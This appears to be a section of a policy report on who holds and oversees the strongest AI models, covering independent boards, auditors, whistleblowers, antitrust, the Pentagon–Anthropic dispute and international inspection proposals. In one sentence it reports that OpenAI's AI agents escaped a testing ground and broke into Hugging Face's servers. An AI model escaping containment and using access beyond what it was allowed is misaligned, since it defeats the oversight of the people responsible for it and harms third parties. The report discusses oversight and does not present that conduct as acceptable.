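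American officials have forced a company to share technology before. To settle an antitrust case in 1956, AT&T agreed to let most other American firms use its existing patents free of charge. Patents are already public, so licensing them exposed no secrets to theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of regulated source mention as a partial model, helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology but can't make private companies hand over their designs.

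### Countries without AI companies

Senator Sanders's fund would pay Americans, and the House bill would create jobs in the United States. If the fund's hoped-for $350 billion a year went to everyone in the world instead, each person would get about $42. That would mean far more to a poor family than to most Americans, but it would cost each American $950, which few members of Congress could defend to their voters.

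Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among the other countries planning their own funds focused on AI (Fortune, 2026). Such funds usually have to buy their shares, so they are mainly an option for countries with money to invest. A poorer country could tax the AI services that foreign companies sell there, but its own schools and businesses would probably pay much of the tax through higher prices.

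O'Keefe and colleagues consider the Windfall Clause's ability to send money across borders one of its main advantages over national taxes, but at current profits the payments would be tiny. Licensed firms could help sooner by charging less for access in poorer countries, as drug companies sometimes do, although resellers might buy access there and sell it elsewhere. An international laboratory could set members' contributions by income and give them equal rights to use its models. Any promise of access would need protection from orders like the American directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to cut off two models worldwide.

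Bengio wants the most powerful AI to serve all of humanity. There is a practical reason for this as well as a moral one, because governments are more likely to stop their companies from releasing open models that undercut a restriction if their own citizens benefit from the restriction.

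## Who would hold the licensed firms and the licensing state to account?

A licence holder's promises about safety and shared benefits are worth little unless somebody can check them and act when the holder breaks them. In his 2024 essay, Bengio wrote that even if engineers learned to control a superhuman AI, the world would still lack the political institutions to stop people from abusing it. He worried about companies using AI to co-opt their governments, governments using it to oppress their people, and nations using it to dominate other nations. A regulator of companies alone would address only some of these abuses.

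### Outsiders on the board

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive or refuse to release a model. A licence could reserve some board seats for independent scientists and people from civil society, such as consumer or human-rights groups. Their influence would depend on the voting rules. If three of nine directors were outsiders, the other six could outvote them under a simple majority rule, but the three could together block a release if approval required seven votes.

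The directors would also need their own staff and a right to see test results, or managers would control what they knew. A company appointing them would probably choose people it found agreeable, and a government might choose its allies. Scientific academies and civil-society groups could instead appoint directors for single fixed terms, so that none would have a reason to seek favour in the hope of reappointment.

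Legal authority may not be enough for a board to control a firm. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A rule requiring every licensed firm to have this kind of board would make such a revolt harder, because staff who moved to a licensed competitor would find the same kind of board there.

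### Auditors and trusted researchers

Outside auditors can check a company's claims about its models, but a company that pays its auditor can replace it. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron, which had published misleading accounts for years, collapsed in 2001. Congress then barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and created a body to inspect the auditors. An AI regulator could go further by assigning an auditor to each licence holder and paying the auditors from a levy on all licence holders.

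Auditors mostly answer the questions a regulator has asked. Independent researchers can look for problems nobody thought to ask about. Giving them access matters more under a restriction, because they can't download the strongest models. The controlled access that Shevlane proposed would work as oversight only if the company didn't choose the researchers or approve their conclusions. The researchers would also need to see training code and unreleased models, since a company may use its most capable system privately for months.

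The European Union already has a similar arrangement for large online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a national regulator to approve their access to a platform's internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. AI companies have a stronger case for secrecy than social networks do, because a researcher could remember a valuable training method and take it to a competitor. Researchers could work on the company's premises and let the regulator remove dangerous details before publication, and the regulator rather than the company should decide which details are dangerous.

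### Employees who report problems

Auditors and researchers depend on employees to tell them where to look. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious AI risks if they report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The law also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

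OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows how much can still go wrong. The company had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing ground in July and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after finding that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information.

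Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press story by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more detail.

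Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company that must protect its weights and methods needs rules on confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them. But if the company alone decides which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, and can dismiss staff for having others, the evaluator isn't fully independent. SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the people staff can safely report to. A licensing law could add any approved auditor to that list and let a tribunal decide confidentiality disputes before a dismissal takes effect.

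The researchers also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from speaking freely. Even moderate fear can make it much less likely that a fault is reported. If ten employees know about a fault and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, that figure falls to 40%.

### Could safety cooperation be an illegal agreement?

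Competition authorities can stop licence holders from merging, fixing prices or refusing to deal with smaller rivals. But competition law can also make companies nervous about cooperating on safety. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

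American law makes it hard to win such a case on public statements alone. Competitors can legally hold the same opinion and jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A company can also pause by itself, as Anthropic did in November. The plaintiffs would need evidence that the companies had promised one another to slow down.

If the companies had made such a promise, good intentions might not be a legal defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that this risk could not justify an agreement not to compete. An agreement among AI companies to delay their best models could look like a plan to sell old products for longer.

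Safety talks would give the few companies with the strongest models a chance to coordinate prices and release dates, and a licensing system with fewer firms would make collusion easier. But strict enforcement of competition law could also prevent companies from warning one another about a dangerous fault. A law could permit them to share information about attacks, tests and accidents with a competition official present, and leave any collective pause to the legislature, which voters could hold responsible for the delay.

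### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

A government that licenses AI companies may also be their customer, and it may want things from them unrelated to safety. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to change Anthropic's terms.

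American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed some offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought existing law had not caught up with AI surveillance and Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing.

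On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how the same company could be both a supply-chain risk and essential to national security.

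Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day the department's negotiator sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had a serious argument that voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company, and that a commander can't depend on a supplier that might object during a battle. Its negotiator said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects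 to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker one to forbid every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth himself said the department had many other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### Conflicting rulings

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo about the risk that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't see, change or switch off a model once the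 department had it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains the judges' disagreement in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority decided that a supplier could be a supply-chain risk without hostile intentions, because the law concerned "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law to stop saboteurs, and warned that the majority's reading could cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considered unreasonable.

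The rulings conflict partly because the laws differ. The one in the California case refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case refers to "any person". But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech rights, whereas the appeals court found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

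Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court agrees.

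### How a licence would increase the pressure

Anthropic could afford to lose its agreement with the Pentagon, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.2% of the company's $50 billion annual revenue. The ban on dealing with defence contractors was a bigger threat, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

A licensing authority could threaten all of a company's revenue. If refusing a government request created even a 1% chance of losing the licence, the same company's expected loss would be $500 million a year, five times the value of the Pentagon agreement. Officials could apply this pressure without an explicit threat by taking longer over the next review, and the company might not be able to prove why. The unexplained export directive of June had already shown how quickly a government could take a model off the market.

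A licensing law could reduce this danger by listing the only grounds on which a licence can be refused and by forbidding licence conditions unrelated to safety. The regulator would have to give written reasons and hear the company before acting, except in an emergency. Military and intelligence agencies that buy AI would have no vote on licences.

Officials may not follow such rules. The law at issue in California already required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He asserted this, but the record didn't show which alternatives the department had considered. Judge Lin ruled six months after Hegseth announced the ban, and a start-up might not survive that long without a licence. A law could let a regulator suspend a model for 14 days, then require the regulator to persuade a judge to extend the suspension. A dangerous model might occasionally return to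 the market too soon, but officials couldn't ruin a company by waiting.

An independent commission would also help, if the president could not dismiss its members at will. That protection is uncertain in the United States. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent.

Competition gives less protection against the state than against companies. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Having several suppliers can stop one company from dictating terms to the public, but it makes it easier for a government to find one that will accept its terms.

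### An IAEA and CERN for AI

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), Bengio argues that the rules for his proposed network of non-profit laboratories would have to stop any individual, company or government from abusing the AI. He specifically mentions a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes additional powers. To guard against abuse by one government, he proposes involving several.

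The proposal separates the organisations that build AI from those that inspect it, with laboratories modelled on CERN and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It describes CERN as following the rules of its host countries, which have obligations to the IAEA. However, CERN has legal immunities in those countries and sets many of its own safety rules, so an AI treaty would have to give inspectors an explicit right to enter the laboratories.

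Bengio does not specify how the laboratory's members would vote. At CERN each member state has one vote, and a simple majority is enough for most decisions. An AI laboratory could require a larger majority for the most dangerous decisions. With 12 members and a two-thirds rule, for example, eight would have to approve the training of a more capable model, so any five could block it. If votes depended on financial contributions instead, the richest members might control the laboratory.

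IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. AI inspectors would have to find large groups of chips and check what they were being used for. Bengio wrote that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty, and that countries might not sign one until there was. He hoped that mechanisms built into the chips could help, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

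The inspectors would have to search thoroughly, because a secret project could reach the European compute threshold in about a month with ten thousand H100 chips, or 0.06% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. A project large enough to overtake every other laboratory would be easier to detect, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model requires.

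**What if a member breaks the rules or leaves?** The IAEA can't punish a country itself. Its board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto sanctions. Under a treaty that copied this system, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could therefore veto sanctions against themselves. Members can also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. At METR's estimated rate, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would grow by nearly 80% in three months.

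The remaining laboratories in Bengio's network could also defend themselves by using their own AI against a defector's. This would work only if they had comparable models and enough computing power. If five laboratories had equal computing power and a government seized the one on its territory, the other four would together have four times as much as that government. If the seized laboratory had 60% of the total, the government would have one and a half times as much as the others combined. A treaty would therefore need to limit each host country's share of computing power, which the country with the most chips would have the least reason to accept. The defector would also keep everything the other laboratories had already shared with it.

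The transition could also be dangerous. Bengio wants governments to have substantial visibility into and control over frontier development, and suggests that companies could work under a secure government umbrella. But a government that brought its leading companies together before negotiating with other countries might then decide not to share control. He warns that reducing one danger while ignoring the others could be a monumental mistake. This warning applies to a national project that guards against foreign enemies but has no protection against its own leader.

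### How far would the Manchester Compact go?

The most prominent new proposal for international oversight is much more modest. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants members of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to reach an agreement during Britain's presidency in 2027.

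This "Manchester Compact" would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for developers to report incidents and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham also cited signs that hackers had used AI in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week. The UK AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

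These measures resemble duties that already apply in the European Union and, in part, California. Extending them to China and the rest of the G20 would be an advance. But the compact as announced is a set of common safeguards, without an international licence, laboratory or inspectorate. The G20 has no permanent staff to check compliance, and its declarations aren't legally binding. Britain also plans to ask other governments to accept the compact's principles before it introduces a dedicated AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

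Human control also doesn't prevent concentrated power. A dictator who could direct and switch off every AI system in the country would satisfy that principle. An agreement meant to protect the public from governments would have to specify which people keep control and who can overrule them.

### Failures under different holders

Each way of assigning control over the strongest models makes some abuses easier and others harder.

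| Who holds the strongest models? | What is most likely to go wrong? | Who could intervene? | What would make this difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One private firm | It overcharges customers, hides faults or decides alone who gets access | The regulator and the courts | Nobody else can supply a comparable model, so withdrawing the licence would harm everyone who depends on it |
| Several competing firms | They neglect safety to stay ahead, or secretly agree not to compete | Regulators, customers and rivals | Thieves have more targets, and a government can turn to whichever firm is most obedient |
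| One state | Its leaders use AI to watch opponents and stay in power | Courts, the legislature, officials who refuse orders and other countries | The leaders may control the inspectors and need fewer officials |
| An international body | Members can't agree, or a host government seizes a laboratory | The other members | Powerful countries can block sanctions or leave |

A single private firm is a poor choice even for people who trust its managers, because a government could take control of one company more easily than of several. The difference between the first and third rows could therefore disappear quickly. Several firms in one country protect better against a corporate monopoly, but they still depend on that country's courts to restrain its government. An international body would depend less on any one country's courts, but governments would have to give up power before they knew whether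 the others would cooperate.

Adding checks helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose a board, an auditor and a court each have a 20% chance of failing to stop an abuse. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. If one official can dictate to all of them, they fail together, and the chance is 20%, the same as with a single check.
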